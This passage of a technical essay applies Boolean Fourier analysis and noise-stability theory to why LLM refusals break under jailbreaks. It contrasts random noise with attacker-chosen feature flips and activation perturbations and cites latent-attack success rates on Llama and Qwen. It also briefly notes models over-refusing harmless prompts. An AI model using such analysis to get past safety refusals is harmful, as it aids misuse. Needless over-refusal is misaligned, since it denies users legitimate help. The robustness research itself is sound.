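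When features are rare, we also have to choose how to define noise. If every feature flips with probability 5%, noisy prompts will contain far more rare features than real ones do. Lubetzky and Steif avoid this by giving each feature a probability ε of being redrawn from its usual distribution. If a feature is normally present with probability p, noise removes it with probability ε(1 − p) when it is present and adds it with probability εp when it is absent. Typos are probably closer to this model, since a random typo easily spoils the word "dynamite" but almost never creates it.

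The refusal flip rate of a conjunction is then 1 − (1 − ε(1 − p))^k. For p = ½ and ε = 10%, each feature flips with probability 5%, so a conjunction of ten features has a refusal flip rate of 40%. If each feature is present in only 1% of prompts, the rate rises to 65%, because a redrawn feature is almost always absent.

If rare features were independent, ten of them would practically never occur together. *Quantitative relation between noise sensitivity and influences* (2010) gives a formula for the size of the conjunctions, or tribes, at which the tribes function fires on about 63% of inputs. With 7,000 features, the formula gives tribes of about nine features when each is present with probability ½, and about two when the probability is 1%. A conjunction of two of these 1% features has a flip rate of 19%. A rule built from independent rare features would therefore need short conjunctions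 to refuse often, which would also make them less fragile.

Long conjunctions of rare features are plausible only because the features are correlated. For example, someone who names an explosive and asks for instructions is likely to mention quantities and materials too. The correlations don't change the AND's flip rate, because every prompt it refuses has all k features, but they can greatly reduce how many harmless prompts a redundant rule refuses. If harmful prompts had all ten features and harmless ones had at most two, the six-of-ten rule would refuse only the harmful ones, with a flip rate of 0.006%. The Small-Set Expansion Theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes independent features.

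Correlated noise can cancel this advantage, because spare features help less when they fail together. If five of the ten features depend on one word and five on another, and noise destroys each word independently with probability 5%, the AND fails if either word is destroyed, which happens 9.8% of the time. The six-of-ten rule fails just as often, because losing one word leaves only five features. If all ten features are present and noise removes each one 5% of the time, the flip rate can be anywhere from 5% to 50% for the AND and from 0% to 10% for the six-of-ten rule, depending on how much the losses overlap.

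### Interaction order in image classifiers

Some older experiments on image classifiers connect fragility with reliance on many inputs. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* defines the order of an interaction by masking parts of an image. Let v(S) be the network's output, here the log-probability of the correct label, when only the parts in S are visible. For two further parts i and j, the interaction is

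v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S).

The interaction between two parts of an image, i and j, is the extra contribution that i makes when j is also visible. The interaction of order m averages this over all sets of m other visible parts, so a high-order interaction is measured with most of the image visible.

The researchers attacked several classifiers with a method that searches for small pixel changes that produce a wrong label. In a standard ResNet-18, interactions measured with less than half of the image visible fell only slightly. With 95% visible, the average interaction fell from 0.01 to −0.059. In another test, they randomly removed 30% of the pixels from images that the attack had caused ResNet-18 to misclassify, which restored the correct label for 44% of them. They attribute this to the loss of high-order interactions, but removing pixels also damages the attacker's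 carefully fitted pattern, which could also explain the result.

The researchers' theoretical explanation replaces the log-probability with the network's average uncertainty about the label. The interaction of order m then equals an information-theoretic quantity conditioned on m other parts of the image. A larger m means conditioning on more parts that the attacker has altered, so the researchers expect more damage. They prove the equality but argue only informally that more altered parts lead to more damage, and their experiments used a different output measure.

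If v is 1 for "refuse" and 0 for "comply", and masked features count as absent, the AND of ten features has interactions only at order 8, the highest possible. The six-of-ten rule has the same Fourier degree, but its interactions are only at orders 4 and 5. Interaction order distinguishes the two rules because masking shows what happens as features go missing, which is also what matters for the refusal flip rate. However, if a rule is the AND of just two of the ten features, those two interact equally strongly at every order from 0 to 8, so damage to high-order interactions doesn't prove that a network's answer depends on many features.

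An overlapping group later tested the link more directly in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025). They trained small networks on tabular data while encouraging or suppressing interactions of chosen orders, then attacked the networks. On census data, one type of network kept 45% accuracy under attack when training had suppressed high-order interactions, 39% with normal training and 2% when training had suppressed low-order interactions. The differences were much smaller on a second dataset, at 29%, 26% and 21%. The networks trained with low-order interactions suppressed also overfitted more, which might explain some of their weakness.

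An earlier version of that research, *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021), found the same pattern but cautioned that interaction order "does not fully determine the adversarial robustness", because training on attacked examples can make interactions more robust too. All three papers share an author, Quanshi Zhang, so the later results are not independent confirmation. These experiments also used changes designed to do damage, whereas the flip rates calculated above assume random noise.

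## Random noise compared with chosen changes

Premise 4 treats a jailbreak as noise. Noise stability averages over all the ways features might flip, but an attacker needs only one that works and can search for it. Suppose a model computes 10,000 features of a prompt and refuses only if ten particular ones are all present. Flipping one feature at random undoes a refusal about once in 1,000 tries, but someone who knows the ten features can do it every time.

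If random noise sometimes undoes a refusal, some change of about that size must undo it, and an attacker may find that change. But even when a refusal survives almost all random noise, a small chosen change may still undo it, so stability under noise doesn't guarantee safety against attack.

### The most fragile input

The local sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of features that change the output when flipped alone. Average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all inputs, and worst-case sensitivity is the maximum. For the AND of ten features, average sensitivity is 0.02 but worst-case sensitivity is 10, because refusal occurs only when all ten features are present, and flipping any one of them ends it.

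Huang (2019), in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*, proved that

worst-case sensitivity ≥ √degree.

High degree therefore does guarantee a kind of fragility, although it guarantees nothing about average behaviour under noise.

The proof uses Huang's result that any set containing more than half of all inputs has a member with at least √n neighbours in the same set, where n is the number of features and neighbours differ in one feature. If the degree is n, the coefficient on the product of all n features is not zero, so the output either agrees with this product on more than half of all inputs or disagrees with it on more than half. Huang's result means that some input in that majority has at least √n neighbours also in it. Moving to any of these neighbours reverses the sign of the product, so the output must change too for the two to keep agreeing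 or disagreeing. If the degree is less than n, we can choose a product in the expansion with the most features, fix all the features outside it, and apply the same argument to the rest.

Some functions meet the bound exactly. Suppose a model sorts 100 features into ten groups of ten and refuses if every group has at least one feature present. This rule has degree 100 and worst-case sensitivity 10. A refusal is most fragile when each group has exactly one feature present, because removing any of those ten features ends it.

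The theorem guarantees only one fragile input, which may not resemble a real prompt and may not be one the model refuses. If a model refuses whenever any of 100 features is present, the most fragile input is the one with no features, where adding any feature causes a refusal. A single flip can undo a refusal only if the prompt has exactly one feature. A later refinement of the theorem does constrain refused inputs, because their maximum sensitivity multiplied by the maximum sensitivity of compliant inputs must be at least the degree. In this example, the two maximums are 1 and 100.

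### A majority of 10,000 features

Suppose a model refuses if more than 5,000 of 10,000 features are present. This rule has degree 10,000, so Huang's theorem guarantees an input with at least 100 sensitive features. The actual maximum is 5,001, which occurs when exactly 5,001 features are present and removing any one of them ends the refusal. But for about 98% of inputs, flipping any single feature doesn't change whether the model refuses.

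Noise of 1% flips about 100 features and changes the output about 6% of the time. The effect is small because the noise adds roughly as many features as it removes, so the number of features present typically changes by only about ten.

An attacker can choose flips that all move the input in the same direction. The number of features present in a random input has a standard deviation of 50, so most inputs are within 50 flips of the boundary. Fifty well-chosen flips change the output for about 68% of inputs, and 100 change it for about 95%. Roughly the same number of random flips changes the output 6% of the time.

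### A flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions

The gap also appears with real-valued activations. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, represents each token at each layer by 4,096 numbers, or a point in 4,096-dimensional space. Suppose a flat boundary separates refusal from compliance, and a harmful prompt lies at distance t from it. An attacker who knows the direction to the boundary can reach it by moving the point a distance t straight towards it.

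In 4,096 dimensions, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each dimension has a length of about σ√4,096 = 64σ. Only the component toward the boundary affects whether the noise crosses it, and that component has standard deviation σ. The noise crosses the boundary 16% of the time when σ equals t, the distance to the boundary, and its length is then about 64t.

Repeated tries help a random attacker, but slowly. With 10,000 independent tries, noise of length 17t has an even chance of crossing the boundary at least once. With noise of length 8t, each try has less than a one in a thousand trillion chance of success, so an attacker cannot realistically make up for the lack of direction with more tries.

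Random noise comes closest to matching a chosen attack when a refusal depends on many features at once. Suppose the model refuses only while ten separate activations all stay above their cutoffs, and each is t above its own. The shortest chosen change that breaks the refusal still has length t, but noise now has ten independent chances to break it. Noise of length 64t succeeds 82% of the time, compared with 16% for a single activation. With ten activations, a 16% success rate requires noise of length about 30t, which is still 30 times the length of the chosen change.

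Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) that this square-root relation holds approximately for any classifier whose boundary is flat enough near the input. They also considered an attacker who can search only within a random subset of directions. If the space has d dimensions and the attacker controls m of them, the change must be about √(d/m) × t long. An attacker who controls a random 1% of the directions needs a change only about ten times as long as the shortest one that works.

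They tested the formula on image classifiers of the time, searching for the shortest successful change for each of 1,000 images. With 1% of the directions available, the required length was on average 4–10% greater than predicted. This close match suggests that the boundaries were nearly flat near typical images. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis to other kinds of noise, including sparse noise, which changes only some of the inputs and so is a little more like typos.

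### Why the boundary is close to most inputs

If a function refuses half of all inputs, most inputs must lie near its boundary, so an attacker's advantage matters for most of them. Isoperimetric theorems give the smallest possible boundary for a region of a given size. For yes-or-no features, such a theorem shows that no balanced function keeps its inputs further from the boundary than majority does. With 10,000 features, at least 95% of inputs to any balanced function therefore lie within about 100 flips of an input that gets the opposite answer.

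This is because few inputs are far from an even split between present and absent features. Of all combinations of 10,000 features, about 95% have between 4,900 and 5,100 present. Majority's boundary is in the middle of this range, and any other way of dividing the inputs in half leaves at least as many of them near its boundary.

Rare refusals are even closer to compliance. If a rule refuses 1% of all inputs, at least half of its refusals are within about 13 flips of a compliant input.

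These figures count every combination of features equally, but real prompts may not be distributed so evenly. If harmful prompts tend to have 6,000 of the 10,000 features and harmless ones 4,000, each group is about 1,000 flips from the majority rule's boundary. Such prompts are extremely rare under the uniform distribution, but correlations between features could make them common among real prompts. Isoperimetry therefore shows that robust refusals require some assumption about the structure of prompts, but it doesn't rule them out.

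### What image classifiers showed

Researchers studying image classifiers faced the same problem earlier. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make the classifier err. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) asked whether such inputs come from a flaw in training or from geometry. They trained networks to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions.

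One network made no errors on 20 million random points. Yet a search from random points on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that, for any classifier with a fixed error rate on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the dimension n grows. Errors are furthest from typical points when they all lie in one cap at a pole. But in high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so a cap covering even 1% of the surface must extend almost to the equator. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) gives similar bounds for boundaries of any shape.

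In this setting, moving errors much further away requires having far fewer of them. Eliminating them entirely is possible, since a simpler network with unlimited training data learned to separate the spheres perfectly.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used noise to predict how far away errors would be in real images. For a flat boundary,

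distance to nearest error = z × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and z is the number of standard deviations that a bell curve exceeds as often as the classifier errs. For a 1% error rate, z is 2.33. The images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, have 3,072 dimensions, so noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 5.5. If it causes errors 1% of the time, the formula puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23, about 24 times closer.

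Ford and colleagues measured the error rate under random noise and the distance to the nearest adversarial example for several networks, on CIFAR-10 and on the larger photographs of ImageNet. For most images, the nearest adversarial example was about as close as expected from the error rate, so a strangely shaped boundary is not needed to explain it.

They also applied an isoperimetric theorem for Gaussian noise, which doesn't assume a flat boundary. Under this theorem, if noise causes errors at some rate below one half, at least half of the noisy images lie within z × σ of an error. The theorem doesn't bound the original image's distance from an error, which depends on the boundary's shape.

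Training can affect robustness to random noise and robustness to chosen changes differently. Training on Gaussian noise mostly improved accuracy under noise, and training on adversarial examples mostly increased the distance to the nearest error, but on CIFAR-10 each improved both. The exception was a network trained on adversarial examples of MNIST handwritten digits, which became more robust to small chosen changes but no more accurate under noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a boundary that was far from flat.

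Gilmer and colleagues found that the geometry of MNIST allows much more robustness than an ordinary network achieves at about the same accuracy. They constructed an artificial set of errors that contained 1% of the images but was 6.59 away from the images on average. An ordinary network had an error rate of 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average. More recently, Zhao called the sphere results a warning about geometry and judged that they probably don't explain practical adversarial examples on their own, because real data may have structure that a uniform sphere lacks.

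For refusals, an error means complying with a harmful request. Suppose random noise in a model's activations caused compliance 1% of the time, and the boundary between refusal and compliance were roughly flat. In 4,096 dimensions, a chosen change about 27 times shorter than the noise would also cause compliance. Tests that use only random noise could therefore reveal a weakness to chosen changes before anyone finds the attack. But the calculation assumes Gaussian noise in activations, so it doesn't directly apply when typos cause compliance 1% of the time.

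### Stability requires influential features

A designer might try to avoid the problem by choosing the most stable refusal function possible. The influence of a feature is the probability that flipping it changes the output, so average sensitivity is the sum of the influences. In a majority vote over 10,000 features, each feature has an influence of only about 0.8%.

Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz (2008), in *Noise stability of functions with low influences*, proved a conjecture with the name "majority is stablest". Choose a noise level and any small margin ε. If a function refuses half of all inputs and every feature's influence is small enough, then

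noise stability ≤ (2/π) × arcsin(1 − 2δ) + ε.

The first term on the right is the stability of a majority vote over very many features. The required bound on the influences depends on the noise level and ε, but not on the number of features. *Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability* (2012) shows that a function with low influences can come near this limit only if it is close to a weighted majority.

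To be clearly more stable than majority, a balanced refusal function must therefore have at least one feature with substantial influence. The following rules all refuse about half of all inputs:

| Rule | Largest influence | Noise sensitivity at 5% noise | Chosen flips needed for a typical input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 100% | 5% | 1 |
| Majority of three | 50% | 7.1% | 1 |
| Majority of 10,000 | 0.8% | 14.4% | About 34 |

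The rules that best resist random noise are the easiest to defeat with a chosen change. In a balanced function, a feature's influence is also the share of refusals that flipping it would undo. For example, flipping one known feature in the majority of three undoes half of all refusals.

Spreading influence widely doesn't stop an attacker with limited control either. Mossel and colleagues proved the "It ain't over till it's over" conjecture about elections. If we reveal a random 90% of the votes under a balanced rule in which no voter has much influence, then with high probability each candidate still has some fixed minimum chance of winning. If the two candidates are refusal and compliance, an attacker who controls the remaining 10% can therefore nearly always choose votes that produce compliance, much as Fawzi and colleagues' attacker could succeed within a random subset of directions.

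Ehud Friedgut's junta theorem (1998) shows that a function with low average sensitivity is close to a junta, which is a function that depends on only a few of its features. If a function has average sensitivity I, then for any ε there is a junta that agrees with it on all but a share ε of inputs and depends on at most 2^(C × I/ε) features, where C is a constant. This bound doesn't depend on the total number of features. A refusal function with a million features and an average sensitivity of 2 must therefore be close to one that ignores nearly all of them, provided the bound is far below a million.

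The bound has to grow very quickly, because the tribes rule with 7,090 features has an average sensitivity of only about 7 even though all its features matter equally. The theorem also gives no useful bound for the majority rule on 10,000 features, whose average sensitivity is about 80. That rule can be fairly stable at 1% noise without being close to a small junta, because most of the flips cancel out.

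Both theorems are less informative about rules that rarely refuse. A function that always complies depends on no features, yet it agrees with the AND of ten features on 99.9% of inputs. To learn anything about the refusals from Friedgut's theorem, we would need an ε smaller than the share of inputs refused, which would make the bound on the number of features enormous.

A feature that strongly influences refusal is not necessarily easy for an attacker to change. If refusal depends mainly on whether the request is harmful, and the model judges this well, an attacker can flip the feature only by asking for something harmless. The model is vulnerable if it relies on an imperfect sign of harm, such as a particular word or an internal direction, which an attacker can change while still making the same harmful request.

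### Random and chosen changes inside language models

In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared random changes to a model's activations with changes chosen using its gradients. They used 100 harmful requests and had another language model judge the responses. At the most vulnerable layer, random changes had an attack success rate of 41% on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 82% for chosen changes. For the chat version of Qwen 2.5 7B, the rates were 45% and 74%.

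These rates look much closer together than a 64-fold difference in length might suggest, but the experiment compared success rates at one size, not the sizes needed for equal success. Both the random and the chosen changes were large, as large as the activations themselves. If the boundary were flat and every request were equally far from it, a random success rate of 41% would imply that a perfectly chosen change about 280 times shorter could also work, which the experiment couldn't test using a single size.

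The boundary may also curve away from the gradient's direction over such a large distance. For the version of Llama without chat training, chosen changes did slightly worse than random ones at the most vulnerable layer (64% compared with 69%). But in a separate test on a smaller Llama model, the likelihood of the original answer fell much more steeply in the chosen direction than in a random one.

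The difference between random and chosen changes almost disappeared when a request counted as broken if an attack worked at any layer. For the Llama chat model, the success rates were 96% for random changes and 99% for chosen ones. This count gives the random attack one try per layer, so it partly measures the benefit of repeated tries.

*Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the research, reports that which layer is most vulnerable can change after training meant to make the model more robust. Some requests were vulnerable at every layer. A defence that protects only the layer where noise did the most damage may therefore leave other layers open to attack.

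Changing the prompt itself can reveal a much wider gap between apparent and worst-case robustness. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that most of the non-random defences they tested preserved almost no refusals when attackers chose the changes with full knowledge of the model and the defence.

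## Which functions transformers tend to learn

The refusal rules so far, from the AND of ten features to the majority of 10,000, were written by hand. Training instead adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs match the examples, and many functions would match them equally well. If training rarely produces functions with much weight at high degree, premises 2 and 3 rarely apply to trained models.

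Transformers can compute some functions that are hard for them to learn. Researchers have built transformers by hand that compute the parity of a string of bits, but such a solution is hard to find by training, and a trained transformer that works on short strings fails on longer ones. Recurrent networks, an older architecture that reads its input one token at a time, learn parity easily.

### Why parity is hard

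A transformer's attention layers combine information from different tokens by taking weighted averages. Changing one of n tokens typically changes the average by about 1/n. To compute parity, the network must reverse its output whenever any one bit flips, so it has to amplify this small difference. It can do this with layer normalisation, which divides a token's activations by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is close to zero, small differences become large.

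In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin prove that this amplification has a cost. Leaving out a small correction, they show that

C × average squared amplification ≥ average sensitivity / √(n log n),

where C grows with the size of the parameters. Parity has average sensitivity n, so the right-hand side grows almost as fast as √n, and either the parameters or the amplification must grow with the length of the input. The average sensitivity of majority grows only like √n, so the bound requires no such growth.

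They also prove a result about sharpness, which is the average squared change in the output after a small random change to the parameters. For a function with outputs of ±1, however small the change to the parameters, on long enough inputs

sharpness ≥ average sensitivity / n,

minus a term that is negligible for wide networks. For parity the bound is 1, which is also the squared error of a network that always outputs 0. A transformer that computes parity therefore sits in a sharp minimum, where the error is low at one point but high at nearly every point around it. For majority, the bound shrinks to zero.

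Hahn and Rofin tested this on small transformers with inputs of 4 to 30 bits. For parity, sharpness rose steadily with input length. For majority and two simpler functions, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. When they trained transformers on 25-bit parity, the error fell suddenly and sharpness jumped at the same time.

They also trained transformers on random functions of ten bits, showing them 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs. The learned functions had lower average sensitivity than the targets, and the difference was larger with fewer examples. This also implies a bias towards low degree, because average sensitivity is the sum of k × W(k). If a function has a fixed share of its weight at degrees proportional to n, its average sensitivity must also be proportional to n, so a transformer that computes it must be at a sharp minimum.

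The theorem describes the limit of very long inputs and doesn't prove where training ends up. It also covers only encoders, in which every token can attend to every other, while in chat models each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Writing out intermediate results makes even parity easy for a transformer, since each step then has low sensitivity.

### Conjunctions remain possible

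The bias against sensitive functions does not rule out the conjunctions in premise 1. The AND of ten features has an average sensitivity of 0.02, and adding features lowers it further, so the bound on sharpness is practically zero. A long conjunction is therefore simpler than a majority vote by this measure, even though its refusals are much more fragile.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond average sensitivity and counts how many inputs have each level of local sensitivity. It proves that a transformer with random parameters almost surely computes a function that, on long enough strings, has many inputs where no single bit flip changes the output. Parity and the function that returns the first bit have no such inputs, so a random transformer almost surely computes neither on long enough strings,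 even though the first-bit function has an average sensitivity of 1. Transformers still learn the first-bit function well at the lengths researchers usually test.

Majority has exponentially many of these insensitive inputs, and Kövér and colleagues found that transformers learned it reliably. An AND has even more, because no single flip changes its output when at least two features are missing. For ten features, this is true of 1,013 of the 1,024 inputs. These theorems make a parity-like refusal function unlikely, but an AND remains possible.

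### The simplest fit to the training data

Experiments had found the bias before a theorem explained it. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. They gave untrained networks random parameters and estimated their sensitivity, meaning how often flipping one random bit of the input changed the output. For a random Boolean function, this happens about half the time. When the parameters were drawn from a wide range, transformers were usually far less sensitive than that, and less sensitive than LSTMs. With the starting values developers normally use, both had low sensitivity.

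They then trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels. Sensitivity rose gradually during training but ended much lower in the transformers. It also rose gradually when the models learned to tell positive from negative opinions in two datasets of real text. In another test, the correct label depended on only a few bits and 10% of the training labels were wrong. The transformers still learned the rule almost perfectly, while the LSTMs overfitted.

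*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) proposes that, among the functions that fit the training data, a network tends to learn the one with the least weight at high degree. The comparison starts with the weight at the highest degree and moves down a degree whenever there is a tie. The paper proves this tendency for two simplified types of network. Its evidence for transformers is experimental and covers three example functions.

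The dynamite example shows what this would mean for refusals. Suppose every prompt in the safety training asks how to make something, so x₁ is always +1. The AND then becomes

−½ + ½ + ½x₂ + ½x₂ = x₂.

The lowest-degree fit ignores the first feature and refuses whenever the prompt names a dangerous thing. It makes no errors on the training prompts, but it also refuses "Who invented dynamite?", the kind of mistake that XSTest found in real models.

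The same preference can also make refusals more robust. Suppose the harmful training prompts have all ten features and the harmless ones have none. The AND fits these examples, and so does any single feature, but the function with the least high-degree weight is the average of all ten:

(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀)/10.

The average of the ten features has degree 1, and its weight at that degree is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, compared with 1 for a single feature. If the model refuses whenever the average is positive, it has learned the six-of-ten rule. It will then still refuse a harmful prompt that loses any four of its ten features.

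To learn the AND instead, the model would need near misses in its training data, such as harmless prompts with nine of the ten features. Developers who add such prompts to reduce unnecessary refusals could therefore make the remaining refusals more fragile. This is a prediction from the simplified theory, and the experiments on Boolean functions didn't test it on refusals.

### Noise in the training data

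A function with low average sensitivity copes well with noise on average. If a model has learned from clean inputs, then

error on noisy inputs ≤ error on clean inputs + δ × average sensitivity.

In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) use this inequality to explain why transformers trained on clean data often classify noisy inputs correctly, a finding they credit to Vasudeva and colleagues. The inequality is a weak guarantee for refusals, because a model that refuses only when many conditions all hold (a long AND) has a tiny average sensitivity, yet changing any one of those conditions removes the refusal.

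Peters and colleagues then made the training inputs noisy too. They flipped each bit with a fixed probability, kept the original label, and tested the trained model on clean inputs. The best predictor for noisy inputs is the target function's majority vote over noisy copies of the input, which may differ from the target function and is often simpler.

Transformers could learn parity, and majority with an odd number of voters, from noisy data. For these functions the best predictor is the same as the target, but for most functions the two differ. According to the paper's formula, a random function of n bits has an average sensitivity of about 0.50n, while the best predictor under 25% noise has an average sensitivity of about 0.30n. In 3,200 experiments with random functions of five to eight relevant bits, transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy inputs but generally failed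 to learn the target.

This could mean that the transformers had found the more accurate answer. To isolate the effect of simplicity, Peters and colleagues built a target for which a much simpler function was almost as accurate on noisy inputs. The transformers learned the simpler function. Adding a penalty for low sensitivity to the training objective let them learn the target, but only if the penalty had the right strength.

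We can do the same calculation for a conjunction of k features. Suppose all combinations of the features are equally common. If a noisy input has all k features, the probability that the original also had them is (1 − δ)^k. Once this falls below one half, the best predictor always complies. With 5% noise, this happens at 14 features.

Safety training data contain a far larger share of harmful prompts than random combinations of features would. Suppose half of the training prompts have all ten features and the other half have random combinations. With 5% noise, the best predictor refuses any prompt with at least eight features, because one or two missing features are more likely to be due to noise. Under this rule, noise flips the refusal of a prompt with all ten features 1.2% of the time, compared with 40% under the AND rule. Noisy training data can therefore either eliminate a refusal rule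 or make it more robust, depending on how many harmful examples the data contain.

### Influential tokens in language models

Most of this evidence comes from small networks and strings of bits. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, by Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, examines language models, but only ones released before 2025. The paper criticizes average sensitivity as a measure of simplicity because it measures the effect of changing one input at a time and doesn't extend naturally to real-valued activations. Noise stability measures the effect of changing all inputs at once and works for both bits and real-valued activations.

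Their other objection rests on measurements of how strongly small changes to the numbers representing each token affected the output of GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma 2B, using texts of 256 tokens. In each model, only five to ten tokens had at least a tenth of the total influence. Haris and colleagues contrast this with Friedgut's junta theorem, which by their calculation allows up to 1,024 such tokens. That comparison exaggerates the gap, since no more than ten tokens can each have a tenth of the total. But if at least five do, they account for at least half of the total influence, so the models still behaved somewhat like juntas.

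The first and last tokens were consistently the most influential, so part of the concentration of influence comes from position. The most influential tokens were not necessarily the most meaningful. Every token had some influence, so none of the models was exactly a junta.

The researchers also used the tail bound to limit how much Fourier weight the models could have at high degree:

| Model | Limit from noise stability | Limit from average sensitivity |
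|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 2% | 19% |
| BERT | 2% | 4% |
| Gemma | 1.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-2 | 0.05% | 0.3% |

The limits from noise stability put at most 2% of any model's total weight at about degree 15 or above. (The paper gives these shares as decimals but labels them percentages, which would make them a hundred times smaller.) With ρ = 0.9, for example, a limit of 2% requires a noise stability of at least 98.4% of the total weight. Because these are calculated upper limits and the spectra weren't measured, the true weights could be much lower.

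We can learn little about rare refusals from even a tight limit on total weight. If a rule refuses a share α of all inputs, only 4α(1 − α) of its weight lies above degree 0. For a rule that refuses 0.5% of inputs, this is just under 2%, all of which could lie at degree 15 or above without breaking the limit.

### How noise passes through layers

How noise affects a whole network depends on how each layer changes the noise. Haris and colleagues analysed very high-dimensional attention layers. If the layer compares tokens by their direct similarity, each token attends almost entirely to itself, and the layer's stability is proportional to ρ. If the comparison uses random weights, each token attends to one randomly chosen token. Noise may change which token is chosen, so stability is multiplied by the probability that the choice stays the same.

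For a stack of ReLU layers, repeatedly applying an approximate formula for the stability of one layer gives a limit of about 0.21, which the paper calls weak dampening. But the formula doesn't correct for the ReLU halving the total weight, so some of the dampening is only a weaker signal. Relative to the total weight, one ReLU layer turns a correlation of 0.9 into a stability of 0.91, a slight improvement.

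Other networks amplify noise dramatically. Jonasson, Steif and Zetterqvist (2023), in *Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification*, studied untrained networks whose units each take a randomly weighted vote of the layer below and output +1 or −1. If a share v of the units in one layer differ between the original and noisy inputs, the expected share in the next layer is

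(2/π) × arctan √(v/(1 − v)).

Starting from 1%, this gives roughly 6%, 16%, 26%, 34% and 40% over five layers, approaching 50%, which is pure chance. Jonasson and colleagues prove that these networks are noise stable if their depth is bounded, and noise sensitive if their depth grows with the number of inputs, however slowly.

The same paper shows that correlated weights can make even deep networks stable, so depth alone doesn't determine stability. In *Random Spiking Neural Networks are Stable and Spectrally Simple*, Araya, Datres and Kutyniok (2025) found that another type of random network, loosely modelled on biological neurons, usually gives the same answer after up to roughly √n of its n inputs flip. In their experiments, training tended to increase stability further. Results about one type of random network therefore can't simply be applied to another, let alone to a trained chat model.

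Training can also target stability directly. Haris and colleagues add a term to the training objective that rewards a model for giving similar outputs on a text and on a copy with some tokens replaced at random. This requires one extra run of the model per training step. When trained to add numbers and take the remainder after division by 113, a small transformer learned the rule after about 3,300 steps with the added term, instead of 4,500. On a language dataset, training reached high accuracy in about 75% fewer steps. The model's noise stability stayed high, while an ordinarily trained model's kept falling.

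The experiments with this method did not include refusals. Rewarding stability across all prompts might not make refusals more robust, because the choice between complying and refusing is already very stable when a model complies with almost every prompt. Developers would probably have to reward stability specifically on harmful prompts.

### Fourier expansions near one prompt

In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) estimate a large model's Fourier expansion near a single prompt. They replace different subsets of the prompt's words with a mask and record the model's output each time. The output is then a function of yes-or-no inputs, one for whether each word is present. A text of 100 words has 2¹⁰⁰ possible products of these inputs, so SPEX searches only for the few with large coefficients.

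For the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", SPEX found that a sentiment model relied on "never" and "fails" jointly. A method that scores each word separately misses this. Most of the important products in the SPEX experiments had fewer than five inputs, even though SPEX can handle texts with about 1,000 inputs.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of model runs about tenfold by using a pattern in these expansions. If a product of several words has a large coefficient, the products that leave out one of those words usually do too. On two tasks, about 200 coefficients reproduced the model's output as well as a fuller expansion did.

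This pattern is compatible with conjunctions, since an AND has an equal coefficient on every non-empty product of its features. The small number of coefficients is harder to reconcile with a long AND. An AND of ten words spreads its weight over 1,023 products, so 200 coefficients would capture only about a fifth of its variation. However, such an AND could go unnoticed if other words had a much larger effect on the output.

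*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar simplicity using ANDs and ORs of words instead of Fourier products. For a given prompt, 50 to 150 of these were enough to describe how a model scored its next word. Those shared by two models tended to involve fewer words than those specific to one model, whose effects largely cancelled out. Co-author Quanshi Zhang also worked on the earlier studies of interaction order.

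Each of these expansions describes a single prompt, so it can be simple even when the function over all prompts is complicated. Suppose a model refuses whenever any of the 709 conjunctions in the tribes rule holds, and a prompt satisfies one of them and has no features from the others. Masking that prompt's words would reveal only one conjunction of ten features, although the complete rule has degree 7,090. Random masking also removes about half of the words on average, a much greater disturbance than a few typos.

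The tasks in these studies included judging sentiment, answering questions, matching images to captions and predicting the next word. None of the studies measured the Fourier spectrum of a refusal decision. Researchers could do this with the same method, by masking words in a harmful prompt and recording how likely the model is to refuse each version. That would test premise 1 for individual prompts, though not for the refusal function as a whole.

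### A simple approximation of "harmful"

Safety training uses a limited set of harmful and harmless prompts, and many refusal functions fit them. If the bias in these experiments carries over to chat models, training will probably produce a simple approximation of "harmful", based on whichever features most easily separated the two groups. It is unlikely to produce a function with most of its weight at high degree.

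Such a function can be stable under random noise and still be easy to jailbreak if the learned feature, such as the name of a dangerous thing, is an imperfect sign of harm. In that case, the failure is unrelated to the function's degree.

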